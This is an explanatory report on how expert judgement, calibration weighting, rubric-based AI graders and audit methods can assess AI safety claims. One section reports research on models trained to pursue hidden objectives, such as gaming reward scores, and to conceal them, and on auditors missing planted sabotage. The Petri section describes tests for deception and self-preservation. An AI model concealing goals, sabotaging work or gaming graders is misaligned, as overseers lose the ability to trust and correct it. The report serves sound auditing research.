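Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists have to judge whether a patient or prisoner is likely to be violent. One approach is an actuarial scale, which gives points for facts such as age and past offences, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. Another is structured professional judgement, in which the assessor considers specified factors but reaches their own conclusion.

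The best-known tool of the second kind is the HCR-20. It lists 20 risk factors, of which ten are about the person's history, five about their current mental state and five about how well they will cope in future. The assessor rates each factor as absent, possibly or partly present, or definitely present. She then considers which factors matter for this person and in what circumstances they might become violent, and rates the risk as low, moderate or high. She doesn't have to add up the ratings, so a single factor can justify a "high" if it is serious enough.

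This freedom doesn't seem to make the HCR-20 less accurate than an actuarial scale. Yang, Wong and Coid compared nine instruments in *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction* (2010) and found that nearly all of them, including the HCR-20 and actuarial scales, predicted violence about equally well, with moderate accuracy. Given a randomly chosen person who later becomes violent and another who doesn't, tools of this kind typically rate the first as higher risk about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

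That leaves a lot of errors when violence is uncommon. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people will become violent, and an assessor correctly classifies 65 percent of them and 65 percent of the others, which is roughly this level of accuracy. She would flag 65 people who become violent and 315 who don't, so only about 17 percent of those she flagged would become violent. Some apparent errors may be successes, because a patient she rated high risk may have received treatment that prevented the violence. AI developers will have the same difficulty judging past warnings if they respond to them with stronger safeguards.

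AI developers could use structured judgement even where they can't build a formula. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees for their overall view on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. In a structured version, Anthropic might have asked every employee to rate the same factors, such as whether the model could choose what to work on, revise a failing plan and keep track of a large codebase. The employees would still have been free to reach any conclusion, but Anthropic could have seen whether they disagreed about the model's abilities or about what the job required.

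The analogy has a serious weakness. The HCR-20's factors draw on studies that followed people for years and recorded who became violent. AI safety has no comparable record, so experts would have to choose the factors from theory and small incidents. A checklist would probably make their judgements more consistent, but it would not make them accurate if the experts chose the wrong factors.

### Weighting experts by their record

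When experts disagree, the simplest solution is to average their answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that instead gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions. Experts answer these alongside the real questions, and the organisers already know the answers or soon will. Risk analysts have used the method in areas such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. A well-calibrated expert would miss about one true value in ten. Suppose an expert's ranges miss 4 out of 10. If she were well calibrated and the questions were independent, the chance of missing at least 4 would be

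P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), summed over k = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.013

An expert with well-calibrated 90 percent ranges would do this badly only about 1.3 percent of the time, so hers are much more likely to be too narrow.

Cooke's own calibration score also depends on where the true values fall. It compares the shares that fall below the expert's range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it with the expected shares of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. If the expert's four misses are split evenly above and below her ranges, and her six hits are split evenly between the lower and upper parts, her score is about 0.10. If all four misses are above her ranges instead, her score is about 0.008, because she is consistently biased as well as overconfident.

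An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative the ranges are. It multiplies the calibration and information scores to get the expert's weight, and it can exclude anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff. An expert with a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 1 gets a weight of 0.5, while a colleague who gives narrower ranges and scores 0.01 and 3 gets 0.03. If these were the only two experts, the first would have about 94 percent of the total weight, so narrow ranges don't compensate for poor calibration.

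Ten seed questions are too few to identify overconfident experts reliably. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time would miss four or more questions in only about 35 percent of such tests. If all 16 of Anthropic's respondents were well calibrated, there would still be a 19 percent chance that at least one missed four or more. Partly for this reason, researchers have debated how much Cooke's weights improve on a simple average when experts answer new questions.

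For AI, the harder problem is choosing seed questions that resemble the real ones. Anthropic could have asked its staff to predict the model's score on an unfinished test, or how long a colleague would take to complete an experiment with the model's help. People who predicted these well would probably deserve more weight when judging whether the model could do a researcher's job. It is much less clear that they would deserve more weight when judging whether AI systems will escape human control, and no seed question about that outcome exists.

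### Reviewers who are present from the start

Engineers who design a nuclear power plant need to know how strongly the ground might shake there. The worst earthquakes are so rare that a site may have no record of one, so the engineers ask experts for estimates. In the 1980s, two large US studies consulted experts about many of the same eastern sites and produced very different estimates. The US nuclear regulator, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better way to produce them. Its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, traced many of the problems to how the studies had organised their experts.

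The SSHAC process has four levels, and the more demanding ones involve a series of workshops. Participants first identify the important questions and the available data. Specialists then argue for competing theories and challenge each other. A separate group of evaluators must set aside their own favourite theories and represent the full range of views that the evidence can support, giving each a weight. At a final workshop, the evaluators present preliminary results and find out which assumptions affect those results most.

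At these higher levels, a panel of peer reviewers follows the whole project. They attend the workshops and comment on the science and the procedure while the evaluators can still change them. In ordinary peer review, the reviewers see the work only after it is finished, and by then it may be too late or too expensive to correct a basic mistake.

Reviewers brought in early could, for example, have questioned the coarse answer options and one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's survey before anyone answered it. But reviewers who work alongside a team for months may come to share its assumptions, so a developer might want another reviewer who sees only the final report.

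Large earthquakes are rare, which is why experts are needed and also why it is hard to show that the SSHAC process makes their estimates more accurate. Its clearer advantage is that a regulator can see which views the evaluators considered and how much weight they gave each one. But the higher-level studies can take years, and an AI developer may have only weeks before a release. A developer could run the full process once for a general question, such as which abilities would make a model dangerous, and then apply the answer to several models.

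Kahneman and Klein recommend a much quicker exercise, the "premortem". Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has ended in disaster. Each person spends two minutes writing down why, and then they take turns sharing their reasons, starting with the leader. People who wouldn't openly oppose a release might be willing to explain an imaginary failure. A premortem could reveal a gap in a safety case with little time or effort, though it doesn't estimate how likely the failure is.

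### How well have experts forecast AI?

Some of the best direct evidence about AI experts comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute between June and October 2022, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

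Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Language models scored significantly higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters were further off than the experts. This is a reason for caution about weighting people by their past accuracy, because the group with the best general record did worse on the subject that matters here. The error is also worrying for safety, since a developer that underestimates progress will prepare its safeguards too late.

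Later forecasts have been better in some respects. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, compared predictions for 2025 with what happened. It reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. These forecasters were looking only a year or so ahead and had seen the surprises of 2023 and 2024, so the improvement may reflect an easier task as well as better judgement. The people and questions also differed, so the two results don't establish a trend.

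Experts still disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, in the Institute's newer panel, disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts, and the uncertainty each expert expressed made up the other half. Suppose one expert predicts that a model will score 40 on a test and another predicts 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The variance between their predictions is 100, and so is the variance within each. If they came to agree on 50 but each remained as uncertain as before, half of the total variance would remain. A developer that reports only the median leaves out both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

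A panel's median can also hide a minority with a very different view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for a test of hard programming problems, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best model to score at least 60 percent by 2030. The Institute plans to identify who was most accurate on such questions and ask what they believe about other topics, which is close to the idea behind Cooke's method.

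Nearly all of this evidence concerns test scores and other outcomes that people can measure within a few years. An expert who predicts test scores accurately has shown that she understands how fast models are improving, but she may still be unable to predict what people will do with them.

### Models with planted flaws

Another way to test judgement about AI is to create a problem on purpose and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, even where this made the model's answers worse for the user. They also trained the model not to reveal the objective when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

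*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had limited access, so the difference could also be due to skill or luck. Even if all four teams had had the same access, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from about 30 to 95 percent.

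Finding one hidden objective also doesn't show that people can find other kinds of problem. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that 25 human auditors made 104 audits of research records, some with planted faults. The auditors were not significantly better than chance at identifying the faulty ones.

Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat, because nobody can search for a hidden objective after learning what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a reusable set of 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country's interests, into four models by different methods. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making up to ten guesses per run about the hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour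 in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a real hidden flaw. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and recognisable part of the model.

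### Testing the assessors

Planted cases can also test the people who assess AI systems. Medical laboratories already take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it knows and checks their results. An outside body could likewise give AI assessors models whose flaws it knows and check what they find. This would also give assessors the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill and that real releases rarely provide.

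Such a test needs clean models as well as flawed ones, since otherwise an assessor could get a perfect score by calling every model flawed. Suppose the test has ten of each, and an assessor passes if she identifies at least eight flawed models and wrongly accuses at most two clean ones. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.3 percent of the time. But a fairly good assessor, with an 80 percent chance of judging each model correctly, would pass only about 46 percent of the time. Using more models would separate good assessors from bad ones more reliably, although each model may take days to investigate.

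The cases also have to stay secret. If an assessor knew the 14 behaviours in AuditBench and could make ten guesses, she would include the right one about 71 percent of the time (10/14) without examining the model. A public collection is therefore better for comparing tools or for practice, and a certifying body would need a private one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's new law requires verification organisations to demonstrate expertise, among other things, before the state designates them. A record on planted cases would be better evidence of expertise than a list of qualifications.

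Some current proposals test whether experts agree, which is a weaker test than whether they are accurate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot in which auditors should agree on at least 90 percent of their ratings, to check that the criteria are clear. This is a sensible first step, but raw agreement can be high by chance, and two auditors can agree on a wrong rating.

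Goldfarb and colleagues have candidates for their expert panels work through cases that already have scores, and check how thoroughly the candidates reason rather than whether they reach the same answers. This is reasonable for ambiguous cases, where a matching answer might only show that the candidate shares the organisers' opinions. When a case has a known answer, scoring the candidate's answer is also worthwhile, because someone can reason carefully and still miss the flaw.

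The answer key itself may be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove existing quirks from the model they started with, so an investigator might find a genuine problem that nobody planted. A marker following the key would count this as a mistake, although it could be the most valuable finding in a real assessment. Even a proficiency test therefore needs some expert judgement, because someone who understands the models would have to review unexpected answers.

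## Can expert judgement be written into rubrics and applied by AI graders?

Even a very reliable expert can read only a tiny fraction of what a widely used model writes. To apply her judgement to a million conversations, a developer could ask her how she decides, turn her reasons into a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a model grade the conversations against it. Experts would then spend their time writing and checking the rubric, and anyone could run the test.

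### Turning an expert's reasons into a rubric

Goldfarb and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that builds such graders. Senior experts look at real AI outputs and explain what they notice and what would change their minds. Staff compare these explanations and turn the recurring reasons into a draft rubric. A group of experts, most of whom did not help write the rubric, then use it to label new outputs without seeing each other's answers.

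When these experts disagree, the company has to find out why. If they read a criterion differently, staff rewrite it. If they read it the same way and still disagree, a larger panel reviews the case and, if necessary, settles it by majority vote.

Engineers then build the grader, compare its labels with the experts' and adjust it where the two differ most. The rubric stays fixed during this stage, so nobody can improve the grader's results by redefining the right answer. Finally, the engineers test the grader on outputs they held back. A developer would need to repeat this test with fresh expert labels, and revise the rubric if necessary, because new models will produce outputs the first experts never saw.

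### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), 262 physicians contributed to it over 11 months. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model grader decides which criteria a reply meets. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or deduct points for recommending a drug the patient is allergic to.

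Physicians also labelled a sample of replies so that researchers could check the grader, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these labels and reports that the grader had a macro F1 of 0.709. An F1 score combines the share of a grader's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader cannot score well by always giving the more common answer. The physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77 percent of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

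Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other when assessed in the same way, depending on the theme, so the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports a slightly less favourable result. On 52 cases that overlapped with HealthBench's own check, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

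### News sources and political neutrality

Goldfarb and colleagues tested their procedure on chatbots' answers about the news. One grader sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and records whether a state controls the outlet. Another assesses whether an answer is politically neutral and, if not, which way it leans. The neutrality rubric is a flowchart that starts with the type of question. If a user asks for an argument in favour of a policy, for example, a one-sided answer counts as neutral.

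Two experts labelled each item, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The table compares the two experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with the grader's F1 against the settled labels. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and the company aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67.

| Label | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Grader against settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
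| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled or not | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so the 0.97 doesn't mean the grader was better than the experts. Few sources in the test were state-controlled, which makes alpha hard to estimate precisely. It also makes a high F1 easy to get, because the F1 used here is an average weighted towards the common label. Agreement on political lean fell just short of the company's own target.

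The rubric helped the grader match the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics for source quality without seeing any expert labels. The grader with the experts' rubric had a kappa of 0.79 against the experts in identifying problematic sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. But the experts had used their own definition of "problematic", which included all commercial content, and the agents had no way to know this. The comparison shows that a rubric can pass on a panel's standards. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have chosen different standards.

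Even the successful grader was much better at judging single sources than whole answers. Its scores for an answer's overall sourcing correlated only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

### What Petri takes over from an investigator

HealthBench and the news test start from questions someone has already chosen. An alignment investigator also has to create situations in which a model might misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that automates part of this work.

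A researcher first decides what to look for and describes a scenario. In one scenario, an AI system in a hospital reads in a private memo that administrators will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. An "auditor" model makes up the files and tools and writes the user's messages to the model under test. If that model refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A grader then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception and self-preservation, and cites the passages that support its scores. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the scenario.

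Petri builds the test environment, holds the conversation and does the first reading of the transcripts. People still choose the hypotheses, write the initial scenarios and decide what the transcripts mean. Anthropic recreated one experiment with Petri in about 15 minutes, after spending more than an afternoon on the original. In 2025, it also found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though later models may be better.

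The auditor doesn't always behave like a real user. Its messages contained the word "curious" 233 times as often as a sample of human chats, which might help a model notice that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make tests harder to recognise.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but says the tool is no substitute for careful human review. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that a non-profit had taken over Petri's development. This makes the tool less dependent on a company whose models it tests.

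### How closely can a grader match experts who disagree?

When experts disagree, no grader, human or AI, can agree with all of them. In the HealthBench sample, physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, nearly all of which were judged by exactly two physicians. When two physicians disagree, any answer from the grader matches one of them, so its agreement with an individual physician can average at most about 89 percent (77.5 + 22.5 ÷ 2).

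That ceiling is higher than the 77.5 percent of cases on which the physicians agreed with each other, so a grader that agrees with physicians only as often as they agree among themselves may still have room to improve. In JHealthBench-L, for example, the two physicians' original answers scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the labels they eventually settled on.

Some disagreement between physicians comes from badly specified cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28 percent of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information. They split on about 13 percent of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, and on about the same share where nothing was uncertain. Adding the missing details could reduce disagreement, but the type of uncertainty explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation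 remains unexplained.

Settling on one label per case can also discard the most useful opinion. For example, five biologists might review a model's answer about a pathogen. Four consider it harmless, but the fifth has worked with that pathogen and notices that the answer solves a problem that usually stops beginners. A grader that perfectly reproduced the majority label of "harmless" would miss the danger every time, and its developer would see 100 percent agreement with the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that their single labels remove ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to record it in future. A developer could do this with little extra work by keeping each expert's label and reason, then sending cases with a well-argued minority view to a specialist.

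### Errors that nobody wrote a criterion for

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one error into each of a set of AI-written medical answers and graded both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample and judged in 80 percent of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

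On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher than the altered one only about 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half a win, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version with far fewer criteria per question, the rubric scores were barely better than guessing. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score.

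The rubrics caught errors best when a criterion mentioned the exact fact that was wrong. Wrong doses were among the hardest errors to catch, because an answer can contain many numbers and nobody can list every wrong one in advance. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error they had inserted, the grader caught 91 percent of the fabricated evidence. But it also called some genuine studies fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

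A checker that searches for evidence about each claim caught about 78 percent of the inserted errors in a sample of answers where the rubric had given the original and altered versions the same score. It also flagged claims in 55 percent of the original answers, but nobody verified how many of those claims were wrong.

### Rare failures and false alarms

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 95 percent of harmful outputs and correctly passes 95 percent of harmless ones. A developer runs it on 10,000 outputs, of which 1 percent are harmful:

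| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged outputs, or about 16 percent, are harmful. The grader is still useful, because experts can read 590 outputs instead of 10,000 and find nearly all the harmful ones. But a developer that reported the flags as failures would claim a failure rate of 5.9 percent when the true rate is 1 percent.

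If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, it could correct for this by subtracting the 5 percent false-alarm rate from the 5.9 percent of outputs flagged and dividing by 0.90, which gives a failure rate of 1 percent. But if the grader actually passed 94 percent of harmless outputs rather than 95, it would flag 6.89 percent of all outputs. The same correction would then give 2.1 percent, so an error of one percentage point in measuring the grader would roughly double the estimated failure rate.

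A validation test can easily hide this problem. Rare failures hardly appear in a random sample of 150 outputs, so testers sensibly add more of them. If half the outputs in a test were harmful, 95 percent of the same grader's flags would be correct, but that figure would be much lower in ordinary use, where harmful outputs are rare.

The developer might add a second grader and count only the outputs that both flag. If the two made independent mistakes, about 78 percent of the remaining flags would be real. If they made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 16 percent. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites research by Kohli in which nine leading AI graders gave only about as much information as two independent votes. The exact number applies to the language tasks that Kohli tested, but developers shouldn't assume that each added grader provides an independent opinion.

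### Biased graders and models trained to please them

AI graders also make systematic errors. In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other graders did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to the other graders' ratings. Every grader considered for JHealthBench-L was stricter than the physicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts HealthBench Professional scores for length because longer answers can influence automatic grading.

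A good rubric can remove much of this bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap models graded exam answers almost exactly as expensive ones did, without favouring long answers or their own model family. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less with each other. However, nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answers, and many safety questions have none. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models made substantial errors even when they checked research and coding agents against detailed criteria. Adding more judgements to a majority vote gave diminishing returns.

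*Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's judgements agreed on 97.2 percent of criteria across eight runs, but a grader that made the same mistake every time would be just as consistent.

Developers can also train models directly on rubric scores, as Health-SCORE does. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that such training can make answers more complete but less factual, which is to be expected if a rubric rewards each point an answer covers but misses most false statements.

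The Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an answer can meet more of a rubric's criteria without giving better advice. It scores the answers to each case on 30 equally weighted criteria. Physicians' answers met 34 percent of the criteria on average, while those of 11 leading models met 40 to 52 percent. The comparison is rough, because physicians graded the physicians' answers and an AI model graded the others. Even so, the higher scores probably don't mean that all 11 models are better doctors, since a busy physician may leave out points that the patient doesn't need.

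### Evaluating, judging and authorising

Hill distinguishes three activities often called "judgement". Evaluation means assessing something against a criterion. Organisational judgement means deciding which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation means deciding whether those grounds are strong enough for an authorised person to commit the organisation. In a safety assessment, a grader might evaluate whether a model's output contains a working attack. Someone has to judge whether such attacks matter more than the model's value to defenders, and someone has to decide whether to authorise the release. Hill's argument is conceptual and presents no new data, but the distinction helps explain the mixed results above.

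AI graders have clearly expanded the range of safety evaluations that can be standardised. When experts can state a criterion and mostly agree on how to apply it, a grader can often agree with them nearly as well as they agree with each other, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The experts then write rubrics and check samples of the grading, which may also give them less control over the evaluation.

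Judgement about grounds is harder to write down, because a rubric may list several criteria without setting priorities among them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a university campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is very short and recommends a single option. Each meets two of the four criteria, so which one wins depends on how the criteria are weighted.

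Pan and colleagues gave six AI graders 1,345 pairs of answers in which each answer was better on at least one criterion. The graders had instructions not to choose a winner in such cases and not to count which answer won more criteria. They still chose a winner in 9 to 81 percent of cases. In all 577 cases where a grader chose the same winner after the answers swapped places, that winner was the answer that won more criteria.

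Graders with reasoning switched on broke the explicit rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But when the rubric left the priorities open, GPT-6.1-sol, a strong reasoning model, failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. Better reasoning helped the graders apply a rule but did not make up for a missing one. Pan and colleagues propose requiring graders to declare any assumption they add, so that a person can accept or reject it.

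The study doesn't show that AI models are bad at choosing priorities, because it did not compare their choices with those of safety experts, who may also fill gaps without saying so. Experts can also write down some of this judgement, as in the neutrality flowchart, which lists the considerations that matter for each type of question. We don't know how well such a rubric, or a model working without one, would handle a situation that the rubric's writers never considered.

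It is also unclear how much decision-making authority can pass from people to AI graders. A company can already let software block an output whenever a grader is confident enough and send the uncertain cases to staff. Hill points out that the confidence threshold then determines which cases people see, even if they remain formally responsible for all of them. A company could extend this to releases by promising to release any model that passes certain graders. The case for doing so depends partly on how accurate the graders are and partly on who would answer for a mistake.

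Cheap evaluation could even increase the demand for experts. Hill suggests that it may lead organisations to check far more, which could produce more exceptions for people to resolve. Suppose a company's experts used to read 1,000 outputs a month, and the company now runs the grader from the earlier example on a million. At the same failure rate, the grader would flag 59,000, and someone would have to decide which of them the experts should read.

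## How can an outsider audit a judgement?

An audit typically checks a claim against standards set in advance, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains. Experts use judgement where no such standard settles the answer, so their judgements may seem impossible to audit. If a rule decides the case, the expert wasn't needed, and without one the auditor can apparently only replace the expert's opinion with her own.

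Auditors have long had to give opinions on company accounts containing many figures that nobody can look up, such as what a lawsuit will cost or how many borrowers will fail to repay. Their methods show which parts of a judgement an outsider can check.

### How accountants audit an estimate

Suppose a company sells 100,000 washing machines with a two-year guarantee. It expects 4 percent to break down and each repair to cost $150, so it sets aside $600,000. Nobody will know the true cost for two years, but the auditor has to sign her report within a few months.

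The main rules for such figures are in International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 540. Countries adopt it under their own names, such as AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2019) and FRC's *ISA (UK) 540* (2025), which the British audit regulator updated in September 2025.

Under ISA 540, the auditor has to decide whether the company's $600,000 estimate is reasonable, but she doesn't have to show that it is correct. It is reasonable if the company properly applied the accounting rules on choosing a method, assumptions and data, selecting one figure from the possible range, and disclosing how uncertain that figure is. The basic answer to the objection is therefore that the auditor does have criteria, but they apply to how the company made and presented its estimate.

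The auditor must use at least one of three methods. One is to check the estimate against events that happen before she signs her report. If a company sells all its stock of a discontinued product just after the end of the year, the sale is good evidence of what the stock was worth. This method helps much less with the washing machines, because most of the breakdowns will happen after she signs.

She can also test how the managers reached their figure. She repeats the calculation, checks the repair records and asks why they chose 4 percent. She then compares this assumption with others in the business. If the factory has ordered spare parts for 6 percent of the machines, someone has to explain the difference. She also looks for signs of bias, such as managers who had a sensible range for each of several assumptions and always picked the end that made the accounts look best. Each choice might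 be reasonable, but together they suggest the managers were aiming for a particular result.

Or she can make her own estimate. If similar machines break down between 3.5 and 5.5 percent of the time, her range is $525,000 to $825,000, and the company's figure falls inside it. She needs evidence that both ends of the range are reasonable, but she doesn't have to prove every figure in it.

Whichever method the auditor uses, she must not favour evidence that supports the company. Sometimes the uncertainty is so great that nobody can make a reasonable estimate, and the accounting rules may then require the company to leave the figure out of its accounts.

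### What inspectors find

Audit regulators inspect a sample of audits each year, which gives some evidence of how well this works. The *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) from IFIAR, a forum of audit regulators, combines results from dozens of countries for the six largest international accounting networks. A "finding" in the survey means that an auditor fell significantly short of auditing standards.

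Inspectors examined the work on accounting estimates in 498 audits of listed companies and similar organisations. They reported at least one finding in 112 of them, or 22 percent, the highest rate among the 17 areas in the survey. The rate had been 16 percent a year earlier, although FM magazine's *Global audit inspection findings show modest improvement* gives 32 percent for 2016.

The 112 audits had 166 findings about estimates between them:

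| What the auditor failed to do | Findings |
|---|---|
| Assess whether assumptions were reasonable, including any contrary evidence | 95 |
| Test the accuracy of the data sufficiently | 31 |
| Assess the risks sufficiently at the start | 25 |
| Consider signs of bias adequately | 10 |
| Take relevant variables into account | 4 |
| Evaluate how managers considered alternative assumptions | 1 |

More than half of the findings concern assumptions, where the auditor has to challenge someone else's judgement. Auditors apparently find it easier to check data than to argue with managers about what the data mean. But inspectors may also look harder at assumptions, and the survey doesn't show how often they did.

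An auditor can receive a finding for doing too little work on an estimate that happens to be reasonable. The survey measures how well auditors do their work, and is only weak evidence of how often they approve a bad estimate. Still, these auditors have a detailed standard, professional training and regulators who check their files. AI auditors have much less of this, so it would be surprising if they did better at first.

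### Auditing a claim about automated AI research

Suppose an AI company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can do half of its researchers' work without help. After some tests and a survey of 20 researchers, the company estimates that the model can do 34 percent of that work and announces that "this model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research". The example is invented, but the claim resembles real ones. An outside auditor could try all three of the accountants' routes.

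To check the claim against later events, the auditor would ask for incident reports, results from any improved tools, and records of how the company's researchers used the model in the weeks after the decision. She would record a finding if the model had completed several research projects from start to finish and nobody at the company had reconsidered the claim.

She would also compare the company's earlier claims with what happened, as auditors do with accounting estimates under ISA 540. The purpose is to learn where the risks are, not to condemn judgements that were sensible when the company made them. Suppose the company predicted how each of its last eight models would perform on research tasks, and all eight predictions were too low. If the predictions were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, this would happen only once in 256 times. Predictions about similar models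 aren't fully independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but she would still have good reason to demand stronger evidence this time.

Later events can disprove the claim more easily than they can confirm it. If nobody sees the model do half of the research, it may be unable to, or nobody may have given it the chance. The evidence may also come too late to be useful, because the company could release another model before anyone knows what this one could do. If the model does much better after three months with new tools, the auditor has to work out whether the company should have foreseen this.

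To test how a company reached its conclusion, an outside auditor would ask for the raw test results, the survey questions, the individual answers, the list of people consulted, and the notes from the meeting where the decision was made. She would also ask for documents written for other purposes, which may contradict the company's public statements. For example, the budget might assume that the model will do 60 percent of research work next quarter, when staff have told the public something quite different.

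An auditor might find a problem in the calculation itself. Suppose the company multiplied three numbers: the share of research tasks that the model can attempt, how often it succeeds at those, and how often a success needs no human correction. The company's notes give a range of 70 to 90 percent for each. The company used 70 percent for all three, which gives 34 percent (0.7³). The midpoints would have given 51 percent (0.8³), just over the threshold. A reviewer who looked at the three assumptions separately might accept them all.

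This approach fails when the company and its critics overlook the same thing. A company could follow a careful procedure, record everything and still be wrong because nobody thought to give the model a certain tool. The auditor also has few outside standards to apply. An accountant can compare one manufacturer's breakdown rate with those of others, but there are no published figures for how often a model's research needs correction.

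To form her own estimate, the auditor would need the model, ideally without safeguards, as well as good tools, computing power, skilled engineers and research tasks that the company had not chosen. She could use the company's method with her own assumptions, use a different method, or hire a panel of experts. If her estimate ranged from 40 to 65 percent, it would be an audit finding that the company's 34 percent fell outside that range.

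A company estimate of 45 percent would fall within the auditor's range, but it would not support the claim "this model does not cross the threshold", because a moderate error would put the model on the other side. A moderate error in the cost of repairing washing machines only makes the accounts slightly wrong. The auditor could accept "we estimate 45 percent, but the model may have crossed the threshold".

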